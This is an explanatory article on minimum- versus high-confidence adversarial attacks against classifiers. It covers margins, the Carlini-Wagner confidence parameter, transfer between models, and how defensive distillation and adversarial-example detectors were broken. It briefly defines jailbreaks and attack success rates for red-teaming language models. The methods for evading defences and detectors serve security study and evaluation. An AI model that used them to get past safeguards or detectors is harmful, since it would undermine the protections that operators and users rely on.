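# Minimum-confidence and high-confidence attacks: what they imply for red-teaming language models

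## What are minimum-confidence and high-confidence attacks?

Minimum-confidence and high-confidence attacks are two ways of deliberately making a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A minimum-confidence attack changes the input just enough to flip the model's answer. A high-confidence attack goes well past that point, so that the model is confident in its wrong answer. The distinction comes from research on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A defence that seems to protect a classifier against minimum-confidence attacks can still fail against high-confidence ones.

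The same question arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers and outside researchers deliberately attack to find weaknesses. A test that stops at the first successful attack shows that an attacker can cross the line, but not how far past it the attacker could get, or how often.

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes a score for each class. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't change which class the classifier picks.

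The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score. How far an input lies from it, measured in score, is the margin. For a wrong class $t$ that an attacker wants the classifier to choose, the margin is

$$m_t(x) = Z(x)_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(x)_i .$$

A negative margin means that another class still has the highest logit, zero means a tie, and a large positive margin means that the classifier is confidently wrong. A margin of 5 in one network need not be equivalent to a margin of 5 in another, because multiplying every logit in a network by ten would multiply every margin by ten without moving the decision boundary.

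Probabilities are a poor substitute for the logit margin because they barely change once the margin is large. With two classes, a margin of 5 already gives the wrong class a probability of 99.3%, and doubling the margin adds less than one percentage point. This also makes probabilities less useful for finding attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven formulas for an attack on an image classifier to minimise. With randomly chosen target classes, the formula based on the gap between logits succeeded on every image, while the same formula based on softmax outputs succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the legal range.

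An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Carlini and Wagner use three distances to measure the size of the change. The $L_0$ distance counts how many pixels changed, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. They don't claim that any of these matches what a person would notice.

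### Two optimisation problems

An attacker can ask for the smallest change that flips the decision:

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the classifier assigns } x' \text{ to class } t .$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $d$ the distance between them. Going further than necessary gains nothing in this problem, so the solution lies on the boundary or just beyond it, which makes it a minimum-confidence attack.

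Alternatively, the attacker can fix a budget of change, $d_{\max}$, and ask for the largest error that the budget will buy:

$$\text{maximise } m_t(x') \quad \text{such that } d(x, x') \le d_{\max} .$$

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the two families minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks, and treat them as two ways to trade off the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer against the size of the change to the input.

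Carlini and Wagner's attack can move along that trade-off by means of a single number. It searches for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term penalizes the size of the change. The second, $f$, is the margin with its sign reversed, cut off at $-\kappa$. While the wrong class trails, $f$ is positive, and moving towards the boundary lowers it. With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at zero, $f$ stops falling as soon as the wrong class draws level. Moving further would add to the distance without lowering $f$, so the search stops at the boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, $f$ keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 20, so the attack looks for the smallest change that produces that lead.

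The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between distance and score. On images of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and when $c$ was above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They therefore search for a good value of $c$ over twenty rounds, each with up to 10,000 optimisation steps. Their main experiments use $\kappa = 0$. They raise $\kappa$ to as much as 40 for what they call high-confidence adversarial examples, which the original model must "strongly" misclassify. Confidence is a matter of degree, so no particular value of $\kappa$ makes an attack high-confidence.

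### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two classes and takes a pair of numbers, $a$ and $b$, as input. The wrong class's score minus the right class's score is $3a + 4b - 10$, so at the starting input $(0, 0)$ the wrong class trails by 10. This difference rises fastest in the direction $(3, 4)$. That vector has length 5, so each unit of movement along it adds 5 to the difference, and closing the gap of 10 takes 2 units.

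| Aim of the attack | Distance moved | New input | Margin in the wrong class | Softmax probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | (0, 0) | −10 | 0.005% |
| Reach the boundary (κ = 0) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 50% |
| Reach a margin of 5 (κ = 5) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 5 | 99.3% |
| Spend a budget of 4 units | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 10 | 99.995% |

Carlini and Wagner's formula gives the same points. At a distance $r$ along the best direction, the attack minimises $r^2 + c \cdot \max(10 - 5r, -\kappa)$. Until the cut-off, increasing $r$ raises the first term at a rate of $2r$ and lowers the second at a rate of $5c$, so the minimum is at $r = 2.5c$ or at the cut-off, whichever is smaller. For $\kappa = 0$ the cut-off is at 2 units, and the attack reaches it if $c$ is at least 0.8. For $\kappa = 5$ the cut-off is at 3 units, and $c$ must be at least 1.2.

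The extra unit of movement helps if the boundary shifts. Suppose the defender makes the classifier stricter, so that the wrong class now wins only when $3a + 4b$ exceeds 12. The minimum-confidence input scores 10 and fails. The input that moved 3 units scores 15 and still succeeds, with 3 to spare. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013 conference paper, reposted 2017) gives this reason for preferring high confidence, since a slight adjustment of the threshold easily thwarts an attack that only just crosses it. A similar margin may help an attack transfer, that is, work on a model other than the one it was built on.

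The distance to the boundary also depends on how changes are measured. If distance is the sum of the changes to $a$ and $b$, the smallest attack leaves $a$ alone and raises $b$ by 2.5, whereas the point $(1.2, 1.6)$ is at a distance of 2.8. For a straight boundary such as this one, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the nearest crossing point under straight-line distance. Real networks have curved boundaries, on which a search can get stuck. A successful attack then gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the boundary is far away.

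### The security evaluation curve

To measure security at a fixed budget, an evaluator runs the best available attack within that budget on every test input and records the share that the classifier gets wrong. Repeating this at increasing budgets gives a plot of error rate against attack budget. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, calls this plot a security evaluation curve. At a budget of zero, the curve shows ordinary error. Two classifiers' curves can cross, because the one that does better on untouched inputs may deteriorate faster under attack. The better choice then depends on how much an attacker can change the inputs.

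Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in them. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the budget was the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed. Linear detectors, which add up weighted counts, missed nearly all malicious files after five to ten keywords were added.

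Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score hardly changed far from the boundary, which left the attack with no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards the typical features of legitimate ones, the attack could make progress and the networks failed far more often. A curve shows how a model fares against one attack, and a better attack can only make the result worse. Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how near they came to the best result that any tested attack had reached, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

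Biggio and Roli argue that minimal changes measure a classifier's sensitivity, while maximum-confidence attacks suit a security assessment. An attacker who may change an input up to some limit has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. Studies of minimal attacks often report the average smallest change needed to cause an error, but that average does not guarantee anything about the error rate at a given limit.

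The average distance to the decision boundary doesn't show how many inputs an attacker can flip with a given budget. If three inputs lie 1, 2 and 6 units from the boundary, the average is 3, but a budget of 2 already flips two of them. An evaluator who keeps all three distances can work out the whole error curve: the model gets one third of the inputs wrong at 1 unit, two thirds at 2, and all of them at 6. So if the model stays fixed and the attacker knows it completely, minimum-confidence attacks can yield the same curve as high-confidence attacks, but they don't measure how far past the boundary each input could be pushed.

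The main argument for maximum-confidence attacks is that the attacker's knowledge of the model may be slightly wrong, either because the defender has moved a threshold or because the attacker had to develop the attack on a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues argue that inputs that barely fool the substitute may only rarely fool the original. Biggio and Roli also note that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break defences that had withstood minimal ones.

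### Two research traditions

Work on attacks of this sort began with spam, and with the smallest change that would get a message past a filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary. Every alteration has a cost to the adversary, since a garbled advertisement sells less. The adversary looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost version of a message that the filter lets through, and uses it only if the cost is below the gain from getting through. The paper calls the amount by which a message exceeds the filter's threshold its gap, an early relative of the margin.

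In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that spammers seldom know how a filter works. Their attacker could only submit messages and see the verdicts. They proved that such an attacker can come as close as desired to the smallest change that evades a linear filter with continuous features, using a manageable number of queries.

Researchers turned to high-confidence attacks in 2013. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy fooled a nonlinear PDF detector on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they thought the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if the attack followed the slope of the nonlinear classifier itself. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, built an attack on this idea that aimed for maximum confidence under a limit on changes, and it evaded nonlinear detectors too. Šrndić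 and Laskov later used it to show that PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust were vulnerable.

Research on deep networks, the many-layered kind used in modern image recognition, began with a different aim. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what such networks learn, and looked for the smallest alteration that would change an image's label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that people could barely see.

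Much of the large literature that followed assumed that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, inherited from work that never set out to assess security. They have a stake in this account, since their survey is partly a claim to priority for their own earlier work. The spam researchers of 2004 were also clearly concerned with security when they minimised the attacker's effort. Keeping changes small matters when changing the input takes the attacker a lot of effort. When it takes little effort up to some limit, the fixed-budget problem describes the attacker better.

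### Terms for language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The software then usually samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. A temperature near zero makes the token with the highest logit almost certain to be drawn, while a high temperature makes all tokens nearly equally likely. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies, whereas the classifiers above always give the same input the same label.

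Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A reply that declines is called a refusal, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Red-teaming is attacking a system, with jailbreaks and other methods, to find its failures before hostile users do.

A judge then decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for apologetic phrases, or another language model. An image classifier's label is plainly right or wrong, but two judges may disagree about a chatbot's reply because it can sound compliant without being useful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge finds that an attack succeeded.

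Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its weights (the numbers set in training), and can compute which changes to an input raise which scores. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as the system's task and roughly what kind of data was used to build it. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access to it. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to that model, and can develop attacks on it and then try them against the chatbot.

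## Why do high-confidence attacks transfer better between classifiers, and when do they not?

Attackers can develop an attack on a substitute model (the source) and then try it on the real system (the target). Two separately trained models rarely have exactly the same decision boundary, so an attack that crosses the source's boundary by a small margin may not cross the target's, while a larger margin leaves room for the difference.

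Carlini and Wagner tested whether high-confidence attacks transfer better, using two networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on half of the training data. They built attacks on one network, with the confidence parameter κ set between 0 and 40, and counted how many also fooled the other. The share rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. This was an easy setting for transfer, since both networks had the same design and their training data came from the same collection of digits.

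Carlini and Wagner then used a target trained with defensive distillation, a defence they also broke by attacking it directly. The attacks still transferred, but their success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's much larger logits can't explain why κ had to be so high, because κ measures the margin on the source network. Part of the reason may be that a distilled network requires a larger change to the image. When they attacked digit networks directly, pushing an image into a randomly chosen wrong class took an average change of 1.76 on an ordinary network and 2.2 on a distilled one.

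### How a larger margin helps

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for the damage a transferred attack does. They start from the target's loss $\ell_t$, which rises as the classifier does worse on an input. With two classes, they take the loss to be the score with its sign reversed, so a rise in loss is a rise in the wrong class's margin. The gradient of the loss, the vector $\nabla \ell_t$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. If the attacker changes the input by a small amount $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot \nabla \ell_t$.

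The attacker doesn't know the target's gradient and follows the source's, $\nabla \ell_s$, instead. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ in straight-line distance, the change that does most damage to the source is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along that gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla \ell_s}{\|\nabla \ell_s\|} .$$

Putting this into the expression for the target's loss gives

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla \ell_s \cdot \nabla \ell_t}{\|\nabla \ell_s\|} = \varepsilon \, \|\nabla \ell_t\| \cos\theta ,$$

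where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The damage is the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attacker does as well as someone with full access to the target. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the attack achieves nothing.

Confidence doesn't appear in this formula. It comes in only through $\varepsilon$, because a high-confidence attack takes a longer step.

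Two linear models show the effect. Suppose an input is one unit from each model's boundary and the cosine between the models' gradients is 0.8. A step of 1 along the source's gradient reaches the source's boundary but covers only 0.8 of the distance to the target's. To reach both boundaries, the step must be 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 2 if the cosine is 0.5. The last column of the table assumes that the source's margin grows by 5 for each unit of movement.

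| Cosine between the gradients | Step that reaches the source's boundary | Step that reaches the target's boundary | Margin on the source at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 or less | 1 | No step is long enough | – |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not data. The same reasoning gives a general condition for linear models. If the source's boundary is at distance $d_s$ and its margin grows at a rate $g_s$, an attack with confidence parameter κ moves the input by $d_s + \kappa / g_s$. It fools a target whose boundary is at distance $d_t$ when

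$$\left(d_s + \frac{\kappa}{g_s}\right) \cos\theta \ge d_t .$$

Distances and angles differ from image to image, so some images transfer at a small κ and others need a large one. As κ rises, more images cross the target's boundary, which would produce a gradual climb like the one in the digit experiment. For networks with curved boundaries, the formula is reliable only for small changes.

Demontis and colleagues tested how the angle between the source's and target's gradients affects transfer. They used several kinds of classifier on images of the digits 8 and 9, and trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better the gradients lined up, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. But all their attacks aimed for maximum confidence. They describe the advantage of such attacks over minimal ones as widely acknowledged and didn't measure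 it, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments that vary the confidence.

### The same κ can mean very different distances

The condition above depends on κ only through $κ/g_s$, where $g_s$ is the rate at which the source's margin grows. If the source's scores change steeply, a large κ may hardly move the input.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues give an example of this in *TREND* (2020). They attacked small photographs of ten kinds of object and measured transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained some networks with SGD and others with Adam, two standard procedures for adjusting a network's weights. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack at two values of κ, and an attack with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The results for one network design, ResNet18, were as follows.

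| Attack | Distance moved, SGD | Transfer, SGD | Distance moved, Adam | Transfer, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 3.1% |
| κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 25.1% |
| Fixed limit per pixel | 1.41 | 89.9% | 1.43 | 98.2% |

Raising κ to 30 improved transfer for both SGD and Adam networks, but it moved images by an extra 0.81 on the SGD networks and only 0.12 on the Adam networks. When the fixed-limit attack moved images by about the same distance on both, the attacks on Adam networks transferred slightly better. The source network seems to make the difference, because at κ = 30, attacks built on an SGD network fooled an Adam network 88% of the time, while attacks built on an Adam network fooled an SGD network 15% of the time. Distance doesn't explain everything, since on another design, VGG11 with batch normalisation, fixed-limit attacks that moved images by nearly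 the same distance transferred 83% of the time between SGD networks and 49% between Adam networks.

Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) also needed very different margins on different sources to get attacks to transfer in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*. They attacked networks that detect edited images, and required each attack to reach a minimum margin on the source. With Carlini and Wagner's attack on detectors of median filtering, a kind of smoothing, a margin of 13 on one source gave 91% transfer. On a second source, paired with a different target, a margin of 50 gave 56% and a margin of 100 gave 84%.

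*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents the most direct challenge to κ as a measure of transfer. It tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, using 180 combinations of source model and attack method on the same 200 images. For every altered image, it measured the gap between the source model's leading wrong class and that class's nearest rival, in both logits and output probabilities. Transfer rose almost linearly with the probability gap but had no reliable relation to the logit gap, which is the one κ controls.

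For one source model, raising κ from 60 to 200 made the attack fail more often on the source without improving its success rate against Amazon's service. The paper's explanation is that the scale of a network's weights affects logit gaps much more than probability gaps.

That argument is a good reason not to compare κ across sources, but it doesn't show that κ is useless on a single source. Mao and colleagues pooled images from many sources and attacks, and their regressions grouped the images into only five bands of confidence. Carlini and Wagner kept the source fixed, and transfer kept rising as κ increased to 20, well past the point where the probability gap almost stops changing.

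### Single-step and iterated attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) appears to contradict the rule that stronger attacks transfer better. It reports attacks on four similar networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The single-step attack computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the full amount allowed, here 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An iterated attack takes many small steps within the same limit and recomputes the gradient at each one. A second iterated attack steers the image towards the class to which the network used to craft it assigns the lowest probability.

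| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer, counting only images that fooled the source | Error rate on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Iterated | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that was best at fooling the source transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks may fit the peculiarities of the source too closely. Part of the gap arises because the middle column leaves out images on which the attack failed against the source, and the single-step attack failed most often. Over all images, the first two attacks produced nearly equal error rates, although these rates include the roughly one-fifth of images that the networks misclassify without any attack. The gap was clearer when an answer counted as an error only if the correct class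 was missing from the target's top five. The error rate was then 22–30% for the single-step attack and 13–19% for the ordinary iterated attack.

The comparison also doesn't isolate confidence, because it ranks attacks by how often they fool the source classifier rather than by the margin they reach. The attacks differ in how much they change the image, too. The single-step attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, while the iterated attack's small steps can partly cancel out, so its result may end up closer to the original image.

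In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) followed up this difference by varying the number and size of the steps. They found that the iterated attack transferred better than the single-step one once it ran for long enough, and that transfer rose with the overall size of the change. They conclude that earlier iterated attacks had transferred poorly because they took too few steps rather than too many. Size alone can't explain the result, since the single-step attack already makes the largest change that the pixel limit permits, and the longer iterated attack still transferred better.

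Allowing a larger change helped every attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried. When they raised the per-pixel limit from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source classifier grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target classifier grew by more than 20%. An evaluator who tested only the source would have seen almost no benefit from the higher limit.

The single-step attack also beat its iterated counterpart on the cloud services, by about 7 percentage points. Attacks that look for the smallest change, including Carlini and Wagner's with κ = 0, did worst, about 12 points behind the single-step attack. That fits the view that minimal attacks transfer poorly. But Mao and colleagues found that the size of the change, measured in straight-line distance, was itself strongly correlated (above 0.8) with whether an image would fool a service.

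They then tried changes that used no gradient, shifting every pixel up or down at random by a tenth of its range and repeating this up to 1,000 times until a pattern fooled the source. The resulting images caused errors 39% of the time on Google's service, 37% on Baidu's, 25% on Alibaba's and 17% on Amazon's. These rates were higher than those of many gradient-based attacks with the same pixel limit. The gradient formula can't account for this, because a random direction should have a cosine close to zero. Strong noise may make a picture harder to recognise. Since raising κ usually means making a larger change, some of the benefit credited to high confidence may come from the same cause.

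Transfer also depends on how an attack spreads its change over the input. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks built on other models easily fooled random forests, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no checks on single features. The attacks changed almost every pixel slightly, so they were likely to change the result of some check. For example, one forest checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android malware, the attacks could add only a few features to each program, and random forests were much harder to fool.

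### How far the target goes wrong

An attack can also transfer more strongly without transferring more often. The usual success rate measures only whether the correct class is no longer ranked first. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the correct class's rank after the attack, from 1 to 1,000. They compared three attack objectives: Carlini and Wagner's logit gap, the standard training loss (cross-entropy), and a new one designed to push the image as far as possible from its correct class. All three fooled the source classifier on every image under the same pixel limit.

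| Formula | Average rank of the correct class on the source | Average rank on the target | Success rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 390 | 15 | 76.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 34 | 75.4% |
| New formula | 1,000 | 72 | 75.8% |

The target here is DenseNet121, a network of a different design from the source. The three attacks had similar success rates, but the correct class fell almost five times as far in rank with the new formula as with the logit gap. A large drop in rank doesn't necessarily mean a large margin, because a class can fall many places when the scores are close together. The logit-gap formula also works on only two classes at a time, the correct one and its leading rival, so it probably does little to raise the other 998. Still, the extra damage carried over to the target without raising the success rate, which is evidence against the rule that a stronger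 attack on the source always fools the target more often.

The outcome was different for the harder task of producing one particular wrong answer. Combined with three existing techniques for improving transfer, cross-entropy reached the chosen class on DenseNet121 for 38% of images and the new formula for 70%. On the source model, the new formula was slightly less successful, at 98.9% against 100%. It transferred better because it kept pushing after the source was fooled. Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks towards zero once the source is nearly certain of the chosen class, while the new formula's gradient on the logits stays the same size.

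### When more confidence hurts

In the image-forensics experiments, higher-confidence attacks usually transferred much better. For median filtering, Li and colleagues found that the transfer rate between different network designs rose from 0–27% at zero margin to 84–97% at the highest margin they tried. The higher margin also distorted the image more.

Higher confidence did not always improve transfer between one pair of networks that detect resized images. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, transfer rose from 82.4% to 85.2% as the required margin on the source went from 50 to 80, then fell to 80.4% at 100. Two of the other three attacks also transferred slightly less well at 100 than at 80, and the third transferred slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary twice, so the target classified them correctly again while the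 source was still wrong. This can happen if the boundary is curved, but not if it is straight.

The drops were small, between 1 and 5 percentage points on 500 images, and chance could account for some of them. The explanation is a conjecture, which the paper illustrates with a sketch of the two boundaries. Still, it points to a limit of the linear argument, in which going further along a useful direction can never make transfer worse.

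Raising an attack's confidence sometimes helps little. When Li and colleagues swapped the source and target networks in the resizing test, a higher confidence margin raised the transfer rate from at most 2% to only about 20%. They attributed this to a nearly vanished gradient in the source network, which left the attack without a useful direction. Transfer was also difficult when the networks differed in both design and training data. In that case, even with a margin of 400, attacks on resizing detectors transferred only 17% to 40% of the time, depending on the attack.

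### Smoother and more robust sources

The choice of source model affects both the direction of the attack and how far the input must move to reach a given margin. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised models made better sources on average. Regularisation is a training penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, and tends to make its scores change more smoothly. Such models are also harder to fool directly.

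Smooth sources have two advantages. Their gradients vary less from one training set to another, so they align better with those of an unknown target. This helped even when the source was trained on a fifth as much data as the target. Their margins also grow more slowly, so an attack has to move further to fool them. Demontis and colleagues compared sources at the same budget, so this second advantage can't explain their result, but it would matter for attacks that aim for a fixed κ.

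Simpler source models did not always transfer better to the cloud services. Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and found that VGG-16, which has 16, transferred about 8 percentage points better than versions with 11, 13 or 19. A network as simple as the most complex source used by Demontis and colleagues reached only about 15% accuracy on Mao and colleagues' photographs, so it was too inaccurate to be a useful stand-in. The two results don't directly conflict, since adding layers is different from relaxing regularisation, but they suggest that a source can be too simple for its task.

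Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, is another way to make a source more robust. Mao and colleagues found that it raised the error rate on the cloud services by about one percentage point for photographs of objects and lowered it by about two for classifying people's gender in photographs. But this is a weak test of robust sources, because they used the training method of Kurakin and colleagues, which protects mainly against single-step attacks. Kurakin's network classified 1.5% of images correctly with this training and 0.7% without it when facing the iterated attack towards the least likely class. The small effect on transfer may mean only that the sources had not become much more robust.

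### What the rule depends on

When an attack uses a single source model, a higher confidence margin κ improves transfer if it moves the input further and the extra distance also leads towards the target model's decision boundary. The attacker must be free to make the larger change, and the change must not overshoot into a region where the target classifies the input correctly again. If these conditions fail, a larger κ can leave transfer unchanged or reduce it.

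The same κ means different things on different source classifiers, so a fair test would raise the margin in stages on each of several sources, record how much the input changes, and compare the results with random changes of the same size. None of the experiments above does all of this, so we can't tell from them how much of the better transfer is due to confidence itself and how much to the larger change that usually comes with it.

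## What did defenders miss by testing only with minimum-confidence attacks?

Defensive distillation is a well-known defence that looked sound and then failed, but minimum-confidence attacks were enough to break it. The defender trains one network on ordinary labels, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first network's probabilities. In both rounds of training, the defender divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before softmax, then sets the temperature back to 1 after training.

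The designers tested the defence on handwritten digits with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. The attack succeeded 91% of the time at temperature $T = 1$, 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner saw the same steep decline when they repeated the test. But their own attack succeeded on every image at $T = 100$, under each of the three distance measures they used. The average change their attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05) over the range from 1 to 100.

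The older attack failed because of rounding. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Suppose the correct class's logit used to be 5 higher than another class's and is now 500 higher. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the other class a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in, although the decision boundary may be about as close as before.

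Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the gradient of the difference between logits, which does not vanish. They ran it with κ = 0, so the result did not depend on high confidence. The defense's designers had missed the weakness because their attack searched badly. Dividing the logits by $T$ again made one of the older attacks work, but the single-step attack still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

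Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transferring attacks from an ordinary network, but these attacks reached full success only at a confidence setting of κ = 40. They don't need the distilled network's gradient, but testing transfer only at κ = 0 would have made distillation look more protective than it was. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that defenders attack a new defence directly with a strong method and also check that high-confidence attacks on an undefended model fail to transfer to it.

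### Ten detectors

Some defenders tried to detect and reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. For example, one detector that uses a network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their own attacks and also flagged 28% of normal images.

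They then wrote attacks that aimed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Against these attacks, five of the ten detection methods gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images. The attacks worked mostly because they minimised a better formula, not because they raised confidence. For example, one detector switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. It still caught 60% of attacks that used the obvious formula, but attacks that used a different formula succeeded 98% of the time.

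High-confidence attacks helped when the attacker lacked information about the defense. One defense, blurring each image before classifying it, corrected 80% of low-confidence attacks. An attacker unaware of the blur had to make changes three times as large for the attack to work, but one who knew about it could treat it as another layer of the network and needed no larger changes than before. To test the inner-layer detector, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on separate halves of the data and built attacks against one. Low-confidence attacks fooled the other copy 84% of the time, while high-confidence attacks fooled it 98% of the time but required 28% more distortion.

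### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A clearer case of a detector that failed on confident errors uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's neighbours are spread around it. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of normal inputs, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

$$\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \big( r_k(x) / r_i(x) \big)} .$$

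The estimate is 2.9 for two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1, but 19 at distances 0.9 and 1, because nearly equal distances give logarithms close to zero. The researchers who proposed the measure found higher values for attacked images than for normal ones, and trained a detector on the values from each layer of a network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested this detector on high-confidence attacks that were designed without taking it into account. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 1.5% of its range and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The detector's proposers had told Athalye and his colleagues that they didn't intend the measure as a defence. The test also changed the distance metric as well as the confidence, because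 its attack limited the largest change to any pixel, whereas the proposers had trained the detector on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimised straight-line distance.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, isolated the effect of confidence better. They used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack throughout, with five values of the confidence parameter κ. For each value, they trained the detector on attacks with the same κ as those it was tested on, which favours the defender. They also trained a detector on a mixture of attacks from all five values.

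| κ | Photographs detected, trained at the same κ | Digits detected, trained at the same κ | Photographs detected, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 37% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 31% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 49% | 42% |

The proposers had trained their detector on attacks with κ = 0, where it works best. Including confident attacks in training didn't restore that performance, and training on a mixture of confidence levels also lost the advantage at κ = 0. The detector had another weakness even at κ = 0, where a related attack that also penalises the sum of all pixel changes cut detection on photographs to 43%.

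Lu and colleagues also tried attacks built on a different network. Their figures imply that the share of digits that both escaped detection and received a wrong label rose from 0.6% at κ = 0 to 61% at κ = 40. The detection rate also rose, from 26% to 36%, so judged by that rate alone, the defence would have seemed to work better at κ = 40. Few attacks succeeded at κ = 0 because the target still classified most of the undetected images correctly.

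### Feature squeezing

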